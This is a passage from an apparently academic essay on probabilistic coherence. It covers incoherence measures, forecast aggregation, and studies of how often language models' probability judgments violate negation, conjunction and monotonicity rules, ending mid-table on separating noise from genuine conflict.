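*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) argues that degrees of incoherence are a poor guide to who is more rational, because learning can change who is more incoherent. It assumes that incoherent people update by multiplying their credence in each hypothesis by the probability of what they observed given that hypothesis. Coherent people do the same, but then also rescale the results to add up to 1. The paper leaves out this step because it would erase the incoherence being compared.

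An example shows how the order can change. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. Mia's credences are 1 in two heads and 0.6 in two tails, and Dev's are 0.5 and 0.7. One toss rules out one hypothesis and leaves the credence in the other unchanged. The table gives their L1 distances from coherence.

| Person | Before the toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
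| Dev | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Dev starts out more coherent than Mia. He becomes less coherent whichever way the coin lands, and the toss determines whether he is still more coherent than Mia. Neither of them would have acted differently had the coin landed the other way.

The example in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* is more extreme. Two people spread their credence over every possible bias of a coin, from 0 to 1, and coherence requires that the total be 1. The first person's total is infinite, and the second's is π, about 3.14. After one toss, the second person's total falls to about 1.57 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The first person's total stays infinite if the coin lands tails, but if it lands heads the total becomes exactly 1, so the person who started out infinitely incoherent is now perfectly coherent.

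The obvious reply is that Mia and Dev should have rescaled their credences. Each would then be certain of the remaining hypothesis, and the difference between them would have disappeared. Without rescaling, even a person who began with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would end up with 0.5 in a hypothesis that the toss had proved. So some of the incoherence after the toss comes from the method of updating, and we can infer little about the person from it. The paper answers that no finite factor can rescale credences whose total is infinite, and that statisticians often start with such credences. It adds that if everyone else rescales, all that matters is whether a person's credences can be rescaled, not how incoherent they are.

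That answer is weaker for a finite list of reports between 0 and 1, whose distance from coherence is always finite. Tolerant conditionalization also avoids the reversal, because everyone who carries out such a plan becomes coherent at the moment of learning, but this doesn't show that their earlier degree of incoherence mattered. The objection is a good reason not to treat an incoherence score as a lasting measure of someone's rationality. It doesn't affect the theorem of Predd and colleagues, which compares two sets of probabilities for the same events at the same time.

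### Combining several people's forecasts

When several people give forecasts, their reports can conflict even if each person is coherent. Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle replaces the whole group's reports with the nearest coherent set. If everyone gives a probability for the same event, the L2 projection is the average of their probabilities.

Suppose three people report probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 that it will be windy. Their Brier scores add up to 1.22 if it is windy and 0.62 if it is not. If all three adopt the average, 0.4, the totals fall to 1.08 and 0.48. The group does better by 0.14 either way, but if it is windy, the person who reported 0.7 does worse.

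Wang and colleagues (2011) and Karvetski and colleagues (2013) developed versions that also give some forecasters more weight than others, based partly on how coherent their forecasts are. Weighting changes both the nearest coherent probabilities and which score is guaranteed to improve. Suppose one person reports 0.2 for wind and another reports 0.4 for rain and wind together. With equal weights, both reports move to 0.3. If the first person's report gets three times the weight, both move to 0.25. The weighted Brier total then falls by at least 0.03 whatever the weather. The unweighted total isn't guaranteed to fall, and it rises from 1.00 to 1.125 if there is both rain and wind.

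Weighting forecasters by their coherence can improve a group's forecasts only if the people who contradict themselves less also tend to know more, and no theorem about coherence can establish that. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for every event and 0.5 for its negation is perfectly coherent even if she knows nothing about any of the events. If weights depended on coherence alone, she would count for more than a well-informed forecaster whose reports for an event and its negation add up to 1.02.

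## How often do language models break the rules for negation, conjunction and monotonicity?

The simplest way to test a language model for incoherence is to check one rule at a time. Checking negation, conjunction or monotonicity takes only two reported probabilities. For negation, these are the probabilities of a claim and its negation, and the gap between their sum and 1 is both the L1 distance from coherence and the sure loss when each stake is capped at 1.

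### The first tests

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions about the future. For example, they asked whether over half of the US Senate would be women in 2035, and separately whether half or less would be. They took the median of several answers and counted violations above 0.2 as strong.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, average | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, strong |
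|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.10 | 10.9% |
| Rewording | 0.21 | 30.8% | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 0.23 | 42.0% | 0.11 | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.25 | 58.8% |

The rows use different scales. The check on Bayes' rule compares P(A | B)P(B) with P(B | A)P(A), which should both equal P(A and B), and takes the square root of the difference. A difference of 0.04 therefore scores 0.2, which makes this row look worse than the others. For the monotonicity check, the models estimated quantities instead of probabilities. These quantities can only move one way over time, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest by 2028 and by 2032.

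Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions and found that random variation in the answers accounted for less than 20 percent of the strong violations. They also told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question first and answer both together. This cut strong negation violations from 10.9 to 2.9 percent but didn't improve results on the other two probability checks, so a good result on negation may be weak evidence that a model follows the other rules.

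Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, looked at the direction of the errors. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of LLaMA-2 to judge probabilities for 24 pairs of events, then combined the answers into sums that would equal zero if the answers were coherent. One is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which adds two probabilities and subtracts two. Another is P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B), which adds two and subtracts one.

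The models' errors followed a pattern that psychologists had already found in people. When a sum that should equal zero had as many added as subtracted probabilities, the models' answers gave a result close to zero on average. With one extra added term the result was positive, and with two it was about twice as far from zero. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, but no model was coherent. Answering 0.5 to every question would produce the same pattern in an extreme form, which suggests that something pulls the models' answers towards 0.5.

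### Ten questions about each text

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared two newer systems in September 2026. Jev, a model made by TypeSafe for use inside other software, answers a question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is a general language model with openly available weights.

Each of the 160 items is a text with three labels, of which exactly one applies. In 100 items, the question is whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it is whether passages from a medical paper support a yes answer, a no answer, or neither one clearly. Li and colleagues asked ten questions about each item. For each label, they asked whether it applies, whether it doesn't apply, and whether one of the other two applies. The tenth question was which label applies.

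These questions test several rules at once. The probabilities of X and "not X" should sum to 1, and so should those of X, Y and Z. "Either Y or Z" describes the same event as "not X", so they should have equal probabilities. Y implies "not X", so by monotonicity Y should never be more probable than "not X".

Jev returns a probability directly, but with Qwen the investigator has to choose a readout, a way of getting a probability from the model. The first-token readout uses the probabilities Qwen assigns to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its answer, rescaled to sum to 1. For the stated readout, Li and colleagues asked Qwen to write down its probabilities, but only for the questions about single labels and their negations, which give 480 pairs.

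| Result | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between 1 and the sum for X and "not X" | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Average sum for X and "not X" | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Pairs with both probabilities above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with both probabilities below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |
| Average sum for X, Y and Z | 1.14 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
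| Monotonicity checks failed by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | not tested |

With stakes of up to £1 on each ticket, a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 6 pence per pair against Jev and 29 pence against Qwen's first-token probabilities. In 196 of the 480 pairs, the first-token readout gives less than 0.5 to both a statement and its negation, so a program that accepts only statements with a probability above 0.5 would reject both. When X is "entailment", the average probability is 0.11 for X and only 0.42 for its negation.

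The two readouts of Qwen err in opposite directions, so there is no single figure for how incoherent Qwen is. Qwen's 960 stated probabilities take only eight different values, and 70 percent of them are 0.95 or 0.05. If Qwen gives 0.95 to a claim and 0.05 to its negation, the pair is perfectly coherent, but if it gives 0.95 to both, they sum to 1.9 instead of 1. This helps explain why the stated readout has fewer gaps above 0.1 than Jev but a larger average gap.

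Models may also favour numbers that are common in text. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30, and 17 percent when it was 29. Stated probabilities could have the same weakness, though Li and colleagues didn't test for it.

Most monotonicity failures were small. Averaged over all the checks, Y exceeded its upper bound by 0.013 for Jev and 0.033 for Qwen's first-token readout. The sums over three labels were worse, as Jev's exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items and Qwen's first-token sums fell below 1 on 132.

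When Li and colleagues asked Jev which label applies, its probabilities always summed to 1, so a test using only this question would have missed the excess. Jev's probabilities for the same label differed by 0.09 on average between the two kinds of question. Someone who sets a threshold using one kind of question therefore shouldn't apply it to the other.

### Confidence, double negatives and repeat noise

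A system that gives most statements probabilities near 0 or 1 tends to do well on this measure, because changes in confidence barely move such probabilities. This could make Jev look more coherent than Qwen even if it isn't. Li and colleagues therefore compared the two systems on the 253 pairs in which their probabilities for X were within 0.10 of each other. Jev's average gap on these pairs is 0.028 and the first-token gap is 0.257. The difference, 0.229, is the same as in the full set.

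Leaving out the labels "contradiction" and "negative" raises Qwen's first-token gap from 0.293 to 0.385, because Qwen was most coherent on those labels. Its errors therefore don't seem to come from misreading phrases like "not contradiction", which are a kind of double negative because the label already describes something false. Jev's gap falls slightly, to 0.057, when the same labels are left out.

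Jev also gives slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The answers differ by 0.012 on average, and Li and colleagues calculate that a coherent system with this much noise would show a gap of about 0.013. Jev's gap is five times as large, and it is still 0.063 after averaging the two answers. For Qwen's first-token readout, noise would account for a gap of only 0.006.

Jev's incoherence is concentrated where its probabilities are far from 0 and 1. Its average gap is 0.142 when its probability for X is between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Qwen's first-token gap hardly changes, at 0.296 and 0.272. A model could be perfectly coherent by giving one third to every label and two thirds to every negation, but Jev's lower incoherence doesn't come from such uninformative answers. The label it gave the highest probability was correct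 on 63.8 percent of the items, compared with 56.3 percent for Qwen.

A more serious problem is that the study has no control for rewording. Jev's answers to "not X" and "either Y or Z" differ by 0.060 on average, even though the two phrases describe the same event. That difference is nearly as large as its negation gap. Li and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Jev on a different task, in which negation violations were no larger than those caused by a paraphrase. Some of the apparent trouble with negation may therefore be sensitivity to any rewording. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen with its reasoning mode switched off, so their figures provide little evidence about models that reason before they answer.

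### GPT-5 and complementary probabilities

GPT-5, a reasoning model, scores almost perfectly on complements. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) repeated a study in which Americans judged, shortly before the 2020 election, how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win various states. They ran the model 553 times, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of one of the original participants, and asked it 78 questions per run.

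The probabilities that Trump and Biden would win a given state should sum to 1, if we ignore other candidates. People's sums were off by 0.248 on average, and GPT-5's were off by 0.00004.

This is a much easier test than the one Jev and Qwen faced. None of the questions contained a negation, and the six questions about who would win a single state came first, in one block. GPT-5 could always see its last seven answers, so after giving a probability for Trump in Ohio, it could subtract that number from 100 to get Biden's. GPT-5 kept two visible numbers consistent, which many people in the same position failed to do, but we can't conclude that it would give complementary answers in two separate conversations.

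According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), asking each question in a new chat tests whether a single probability distribution could lie behind all the answers, while asking them together tests only whether the model stays coherent within one conversation. Jev's negation gap was 0.064 whether Li and colleagues sent the ten questions separately or in one request.

### Conjunctions

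The best-known human error about conjunctions comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. People read a description of a woman called Linda that fits the stereotype of a feminist. They judged it more likely that Linda was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

In the election study, 58.5 percent of people's judgments about conjunctions broke the rule, against 18.8 percent of GPT-5's. These figures count excesses as small as one percentage point, and GPT-5's were mostly small. People rated the conjunction as more probable than both of its parts in more than a third of their errors, but GPT-5 did so in only 0.5 percent of its errors. GPT-5 already had access to the result of the 2020 election, so Imannezhad and colleagues also asked it about the 2028 election, with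 unnamed candidates, and its rate of violations fell to 12.9 percent. GPT-5 could see only a limited window of its earlier answers, which may also have affected these results because the single-state answers came first and soon fell outside the window, but the study didn't vary the window's length.

The evidence from other models is limited and mixed. *OptimismBench* (2026), which used only 50 items, reports no violations in English for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini Flash 3, but violation rates of 5 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10 percent for Mistral Large. Haiku's rate rises to 15 percent in Chinese.

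The same benchmark gives reversal rates of 28 to 33 percent for "dose-response monotonicity", which normally means that a larger dose of a cause makes its effect more likely. That is a claim about the world. The monotonicity rule discussed above follows from logic alone, so we can't read these rates as violations of it.

The largest test of conjunctions covers only Jev. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) asked whether it was more probable that a person has a certain job, or that the person has that job and also belongs to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 responses to the original version of this problem, but wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited version, where it gave the wrong answer a probability of about 97 percent.

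Jev broke the conjunction rule in 54 percent of 15,000 responses to 30 such problems, and the rate varied widely with the wording and the order of the answers. Jev may well have seen the Linda problem in training and learned the answer without learning the rule. The two versions could differ in other ways that matter, but a perfect score on a famous problem is poor evidence that a model follows the rule.

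These results also measure something slightly different from the others, because Jev chose between two statements instead of giving a probability for each. Its 97 percent is the probability that the conjunction is the right answer to the question, not the probability of the conjunction itself. The choice implies a higher probability for the conjunction than for the other statement, but we can't calculate a sure loss from it.

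No single rate therefore describes how often language models break the conjunction rule, and none of these tests covers the strongest models of autumn 2026. Models also differ on other rules. For the law of total probability, *Latent Coherence* (2026) finds a 4.5-fold spread across seven frontier models.

### Do theories of human error fit language models?

Psychologists have several theories of why people's probabilities are incoherent, and each predicts a particular pattern. According to support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. It predicts that people's probabilities for a statement and its negation will sum to about 1, but that their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities that cover every case will sum to more than 1. It also predicts that spelling out what an event includes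 will raise its probability. If X, Y and Z are the only possibilities, for example, people should give "either Y or Z" a higher probability than "not X".

Two other theories assume that people have coherent underlying probabilities but report them imperfectly. In one, "probability theory plus noise", a person estimates a probability by counting instances from memory and sometimes miscounts one. If the underlying probability is θ and the chance of miscounting an instance is d, the average report is θ(1 − d) + (1 − θ)d, which is closer to 0.5 than θ is.

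In the Bayesian sampler, a person draws N samples and combines them with a prior of strength β that favours neither outcome. Zhu and Griffiths give the average report as (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 5 and β = 1, a person reports 1/7 after drawing no favourable samples and 6/7 after drawing five. The noise theory gives the same averages if d is 1/7.

Both theories explain the pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found. In each theory, every reported probability is shifted towards the middle, so the shifts cancel out only when a sum adds and subtracts the same number of terms. Their data don't distinguish between the theories, but Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian sampler because, under some assumptions, we can describe next-word prediction as a form of Bayesian inference. One of those assumptions, a strong one, is that the model accurately reports its underlying probability.

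The table compares these predictions with the results of Li and colleagues.

| Average | Support theory | Noise or Bayesian sampler | Jev | Qwen, first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for X and "not X" | About 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| Sum for X, Y and Z | Above 1 | Above 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| "Either Y or Z" minus "not X" | Above 0 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

Jev's averages partly fit a Bayesian sampler with N = 5 and β = 1. The sampler would give an average of 0.38 for a single label, and so a sum of 1.14 for all three, and it would give 0.62 for "either Y or Z". Jev's averages for these are also 0.38 and 0.62. But the sampler would give 0.62 for "not X" too, where Jev gives 0.67, almost exactly the coherent value of two thirds.

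Jev's individual answers fit this sampler much worse than its averages do. The sampler could never report less than 0.14 or more than 0.86, while Jev's answers run from 0.01 to 0.99. Because the sampler draws only five samples, its answers to a repeated question would also vary far more than Jev's do. A pull towards the middle describes Jev's average errors on two of the three kinds of question, but Jev doesn't seem to be drawing a few samples. Qwen's first-token readout contradicts all three theories, because its sums over three labels fall below 1.

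If the pull is equally strong for every event, it preserves the order of their probabilities, so neither theory of imperfect reporting predicts conjunction errors on average. Both theories therefore add the assumption that people judge conjunctions less reliably than single events. Suppose A has an underlying probability of 0.10, "A and B" has 0.08, and β is 1. With five samples for A and two for "A and B", the average reports are 0.21 and 0.29, which breaks the conjunction rule. Less reliable judgments of conjunctions could produce occasional errors, but they don't explain why Jev is always right on one version of a problem and always wrong on another.

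GPT-5 broke the conjunction rule in 18.8 percent of cases and the matching rule for "or" (that "A or B" is at least as probable as either A or B alone) in 18.7 percent. Runs with more errors of one kind also had more of the other (correlation 0.97). Imannezhad and colleagues take this pattern, which is particular to GPT-5, as a sign that a single mechanism produces both kinds of error, like the one in an early "quantum" model of judgment, in which thinking about one event changes how a person judges the next.

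If a model's reports satisfy P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B), then whenever "A and B" is rated higher than A, "A or B" is rated lower than B by the same amount, whatever causes these errors. For example, suppose a model reports 0.30 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.35 for "A and B" and 0.55 for "A or B". These reports satisfy the equation, but the conjunction is too high by 0.05 compared with A, and the disjunction is too low by 0.05 compared with B.

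The remaining explanation, which is specific to language models, is that they may mishandle the word "not". Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, argue that a model processes "not" like any other word, when it should reverse the probability of whatever follows. They also offer a proof that a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation must sum to less than 1, because the model spreads its probability over everything it could write next, including text that is neither.

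The proof concerns the probability of writing a sentence, not the probability that the sentence is true. It doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' first-token readout, which takes the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from a separate prompt for each statement and rescales them. The resulting probabilities for the two statements can sum to anything from 0 to 2. The proof applies even less to probabilities that a model writes as numbers.

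The broader idea that "not" causes the incoherence also fits Qwen's first-token readout poorly. Coherent answers would average 0.67 for both descriptions of the complement, but the readout averages 0.50 for "not X" and only 0.43 for "either Y or Z", which doesn't contain "not". In 30 percent of the "either Y or Z" questions, Qwen put less than 80 percent of its probability on "yes" and "no" together, which makes those answers less reliable. Without them, the average gap for this wording is 0.278, still about as large as the 0.293 for "not". The readout is also too low for single labels, averaging 0.24 instead of 0.33, so it leans towards "no" in general, and most strongly for complements.

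Qwen's stated probabilities are a better candidate. They average 0.34 for single labels, close to the coherent value, and 0.71 for "not X", so most of the excess comes from the negated questions. But this error makes the sum too high, while according to Asher and Bhar's proof it should be too low.

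## How incoherent are language models across a whole set of related forecasts?

A set of reports can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. In the stock forecasts used earlier to compare distances, a language model gave probabilities of 0.4000 for a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 for one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 for one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges exclude each other and their probabilities sum to less than 1, and each is less probable than the wide range that contains it, so every pair is coherent. But the narrow ranges together make up the wide one, so their probabilities should sum to 0.8167, and they sum to 0.7833. A bettor who stakes one third on each of the three events, as described earlier, is certain to gain about 0.0111.

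A check on sums would catch this failure, but there are other rules that investigators don't usually check. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves that a set of statements can be inconsistent even though any two of them could be true together. Suppose the first statement is that exactly one of Monday and Tuesday will be wet, the second is that exactly one of Tuesday and Wednesday will be, and the third is that exactly one of Monday and Wednesday will be. If the first two are true, Monday and Wednesday have the same weather, so the third is false. At most two of the three can be true, so their probabilities can't sum to more than 2. A model that gave 0.9 to each would pass every check on a pair of statements, but a bettor with a total stake of 1 could sell it one third of a ticket on each at those prices and be certain to gain at least 0.23.

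The linear program for the sure loss needs no list of rules. Each rule sets a limit on a weighted sum of probabilities, and a bettor who uses those weights as her stakes is certain to win the amount by which the reports exceed the limit. Searching over all possible stakes therefore covers all possible rules, and the program returns the largest violation per unit of total stake. A result of zero thus shows that the reports for Andrews are coherent. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) also measures violations by arbitrage, but tests only selected relations between forecasts. For example, a bettor can exploit a model that gives both main American parties a 60 percent chance of winning the same election.

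A model can follow a simple rule closely and still violate others. In *Latent Coherence*, every model's probabilities for a full list of possibilities typically summed to within 0.02 of 1, but the models differed widely in how closely they followed the law of total probability.

### Fourteen questions about the next day's return

In a September 2026 study, Andrews and Sarkar ran the full program on forecasts from 15 language models. They picked 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 "stock-days". The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, divided by their standard deviation, but didn't name the stock.

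The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or 1 and above. These ranges can be combined in 16 ways. Two are excluded, the combination with no ranges because it is impossible and the one with all four because it is certain. The remaining 14 events are four single ranges, six pairs and four triples, so they include the negation of every event.

Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a new session with no access to the other questions or answers, as if each came from a different user. They collected 365,100 answers, including those for all the variations described below.

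GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model, had an average sure loss of 0.0021 per unit of total stake. This is also the L∞ distance, so moving each report by at most about 0.2 percentage points would make the model's reports on an average stock-day coherent. The loss was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding can't explain losses this large, because the model gave four decimal places, and rounding to that precision produces a loss of at most 0.00005.

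This was the lowest of the 15 figures. The highest, 0.1994 for Mistral Small 3.2, is almost 100 times as large and means that, on average, at least one report had to move by about 20 percentage points. Much newer models than GPT-OSS-120B, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, fall in between, so coherence on these questions doesn't simply increase with each generation.

### Coherence and accuracy across the 15 models

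The models differed far less in accuracy than in sure loss. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. A forecaster who gave each of the four ranges a probability of one quarter would score 0.2143 whatever the return, so even the best model did only slightly better. Next-day stock returns are very hard to predict, which leaves little room for models to differ much in accuracy. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in sure loss, but only 32 did in Brier score.

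The two rankings still largely agree, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean the same order). More coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Some of this agreement is guaranteed. Predd and colleagues proved that moving a set of reports to its L2 projection lowers the total Brier score by at least the squared L2 distance, which is never smaller than the squared sure loss. For Mistral Small 3.2, the guaranteed reduction is about 0.04 over 14 events, or 0.0028 per event, whatever the outcomes. Severe incoherence therefore directly makes a model somewhat less accurate. For GPT-OSS-120B, the guaranteed reduction is too small to matter.

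Memory could also contribute, because several of the models have knowledge cutoffs later than the sample period and may have learned some of the returns in training. A model that remembered an outcome would forecast it accurately and coherently. GPT-OSS-120B can't have had this advantage, because it came out before the first date in the sample.

Despite the correlation, the sure loss can't replace checking forecasts against outcomes, because coherent reports can still be badly wrong. Incoherence can also overstate how badly calibrated a system must be. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives an example in which a system reports probabilities for an event and its negation, and the average distance from coherence is 3/16. Without outcomes, one can prove only that the reports, each judged against its own long-run frequency, are miscalibrated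 by at least 1/16. The 0.91 figure comes from 15 models and one kind of forecast, and no theorem implies that it will be as high elsewhere.

### Adding linked questions

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B for their remaining experiments, partly because early trials suggested that it was unusually coherent. In one experiment, the prompt showed the returns of two stocks. The model answered the 14 questions about each stock and 16 more about combinations, such as stock A's return being below −1 and stock B's being between 0 and 1.

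Merely showing the second stock's returns made the answers about the first less coherent. Together, the two sets of 14 answers had a sure loss equal to the larger of their separate losses. This is the swamping problem Staffel described, since no rule connects the two sets until someone asks about combinations. Adding the 16 combinations raised the average loss by 0.0024, more than the entire loss in the original experiment.

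Part of that rise could come from asking more questions, since adding events to a set can never lower the sure loss. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Each set had eight events: the four ranges for one stock, and four combinations of one of those ranges with an outcome for the other stock. In a "linked" set, the combinations divide a single range into four parts by the other stock's outcome, so their probabilities must add up to the probability of that range. In a "dispersed" set, each combination belongs to a different range, and the only requirement is that it be no more probable than that range. The linked sets had a higher sure loss, by 0.0010 on average. In a similar comparison using two days instead of two stocks, the difference was 0.0021. The extra incoherence depends on how tightly the questions constrain one another as well as on how many there are.

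The evidence on longer horizons is harder to interpret. Andrews and Sarkar asked about periods of up to four days, and questions that linked the days again raised the loss. But the prompts for longer periods also included an instruction to consider more days, and this alone changed the model's answers. Its forecasts for the first day were significantly more coherent when the prompt mentioned the next three days than when it mentioned the next two. So we can compare sets of questions within a horizon, but we can't conclude much from comparing different horizons.

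They also asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average losses were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077. All three are more than three times the next-day figure, but they don't rise with the forecast horizon. The sure loss could be calculated immediately, years before anyone could score the forecasts' accuracy.

### Changing the prompt

The other experiments returned to the 14 next-day events for one stock and changed how the investigators asked about them.

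| Change | Effect on the average sure loss |
|---|---|
| Add the share of the 60 returns in each range | Lower |
| Add instructions to count those returns and start from their shares | Much higher |
| Name the company | Slightly higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
| Add an irrelevant remark | Higher for at least six of seven remarks |
| Average up to five answers to each question | Slightly lower |
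| Ask about an event and its negation together | Lower |
| Ask about two less closely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

In the first two rows, giving the model the frequencies helped, but surprisingly, telling it to work them out and then apply its own judgment made its answers much less coherent. One possible reason is that separate sessions counted or adjusted differently, though the experiment doesn't test this.

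The irrelevant remarks came from the person supposedly requesting the forecast, who might mention having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70 percent. Such remarks could increase the sure loss about tenfold. A small shift in the reported probabilities is enough to produce an effect of that size. If a remark pulled every report one twentieth of the way towards 0.7, the probabilities of the four ranges would sum to 1.09 instead of 1, and a bettor could be certain of winning 0.0225. That is about a ninth of the sure loss for Mistral Small 3.2 without any remark.

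The two remarks with the largest effects are not clean tests, however. One was a gut feeling that "the probability is around 70%", and the other was optimism about "this". Each session contained the same remark but a different question, so a forecaster who gave the gut feeling a little weight would raise her probability for an event in one session and for its negation in another. Her two reports would conflict only because she had been given conflicting evidence. This explanation doesn't apply to the remarks about coffee and the phone battery, which also increased the loss significantly.

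Averaging repeated answers can't raise the sure loss above the average loss of the separate sets. Averaging helped only a little here because 95 percent of the answers were identical in all five runs. Random variation therefore explains little of this model's incoherence in the original experiment.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the loss to about the level that rounding would produce. Asking several questions at once doesn't fully explain the improvement, since asking about pairs of less closely related events increased the loss. A model that sees the whole list can choose probabilities for the four ranges and add them to get the other ten. Andrews and Sarkar don't expect ordinary users to ask for forecasts this way, but they suggest that training a model to consider related events could make its separate answers more coherent.

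These results all concern scaled stock returns, and the prompt experiments cover only one model, GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar acknowledge that the 15 models might rank differently under other prompts. The order of models with similar scores seems especially uncertain, because small prompt changes strongly affected GPT-OSS-120B.

### Separate chats and a single chat

A second study, using different models and subjects, supports the finding about asking questions together. Filbry and colleagues built 30 small sets of questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Ten sets paired a question with its negation. Ten covered six thresholds in order, such as whether Nvidia's share price would close below $150, below $140 and so on. The last ten paired a question with a rewording meant to have the same answer.

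Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B each answered these questions in two setups. In the first, each question had its own chat. In the second, the questions followed one another in a single chat, so the model could see its earlier answers.

Answers given in separate chats broke the rule in more than half of the sets for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88 percent chance that it would not. It also gave Nvidia's shares an 80 percent chance of closing below $150 at some point in 2026 but a 90 percent chance of closing below $140. With total stakes of 1, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 0.115 on the first pair and 0.05 on the second.

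In a single chat, the rates fell for all three models and all three rules. Gemini broke a rule in 10 percent of the 30 sets, and Gemma in one set.

The direction agrees with Andrews and Sarkar's result, but the rates aren't comparable with their sure losses. Filbry and colleagues counted every violation equally, however small. They also sampled the answers with some randomness, so asking the same question twice could have produced different numbers and therefore a "violation". Some of the pairs are also inexact. A court can temporarily "block" a rule without "striking it down", and a government that loses power before 2027 could be back in power on January 1. These problems probably inflate the rates in separate chats, but they don't obviously explain why the same questions produced so many fewer violations in a single chat.

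Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply basic rules of probability but don't keep a common representation across conversations. The results fit this explanation, but in the single chat the models may only have matched their answers to numbers they could already see, as GPT-5 could in the election study.

Showing a model its other answers may also work better than telling it how the questions are related. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studied systems that divide related questions among several components. In one case, four components each estimated the probability that the largest stock market launch by an American AI startup in 2026 would come from a different sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no component had this information, and the four probabilities summed to 2.50.

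Kotawala then split the questions in each of 1,876 related groups among four language models, and the combined answers were incoherent in 33 to 94 percent of the groups. Some of this reflects disagreement between models, so the figures don't measure the incoherence of any single model. Sets of possibilities whose probabilities had to sum to 1 produced the most incoherence and conjunctions the least, which fits Andrews and Sarkar's finding that tighter links produce more incoherence. Prompts that drew attention to the full set of possibilities either didn't solve the problem or made it worse.

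## Is the incoherence in the model's judgments or in the way it is asked?

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.6 for rain in one chat and 0.5 for no rain in another. Its answers may vary at random, so a second attempt might have produced 0.6 and 0.4. They may depend on the wording of the question or on how the probability is read out. For example, the model might have given "it will stay dry" a different probability from "it won't rain". Or the two judgments may conflict no matter how, or how many times, the investigator asks.

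We can't distinguish these explanations by the sure loss, because a bettor who sees the two reports can make the same 10 pence in each case. The remedies differ, however, because averaging several answers reduces random variation but doesn't remove a real conflict between judgments. The way of asking does matter. Andrews and Sarkar raised one model's sure loss with irrelevant remarks and almost eliminated it by asking all the questions together, and Qwen's two readouts erred in opposite directions.

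### How a coherent agent can look incoherent

A hypothetical agent has coherent credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but each time someone asks her for a probability, she adds or subtracts 0.1 at random. Her two reports sum to 1 half the time and otherwise to 0.8 or 1.2, so the average gap between the sum and 1 is 0.1. A second agent always reports 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, which also gives a gap of 0.1. A third agent starts from the second agent's conflicting probabilities and adds the same random noise as the first.

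The table shows the average gap that each agent would produce in a long simulation if the investigator averaged several answers to each question before adding the two averages.

| Answers averaged per question | Coherent but noisy | Steady conflict | Conflict and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 4 | 0.055 | 0.100 | 0.104 |
| 16 | 0.028 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
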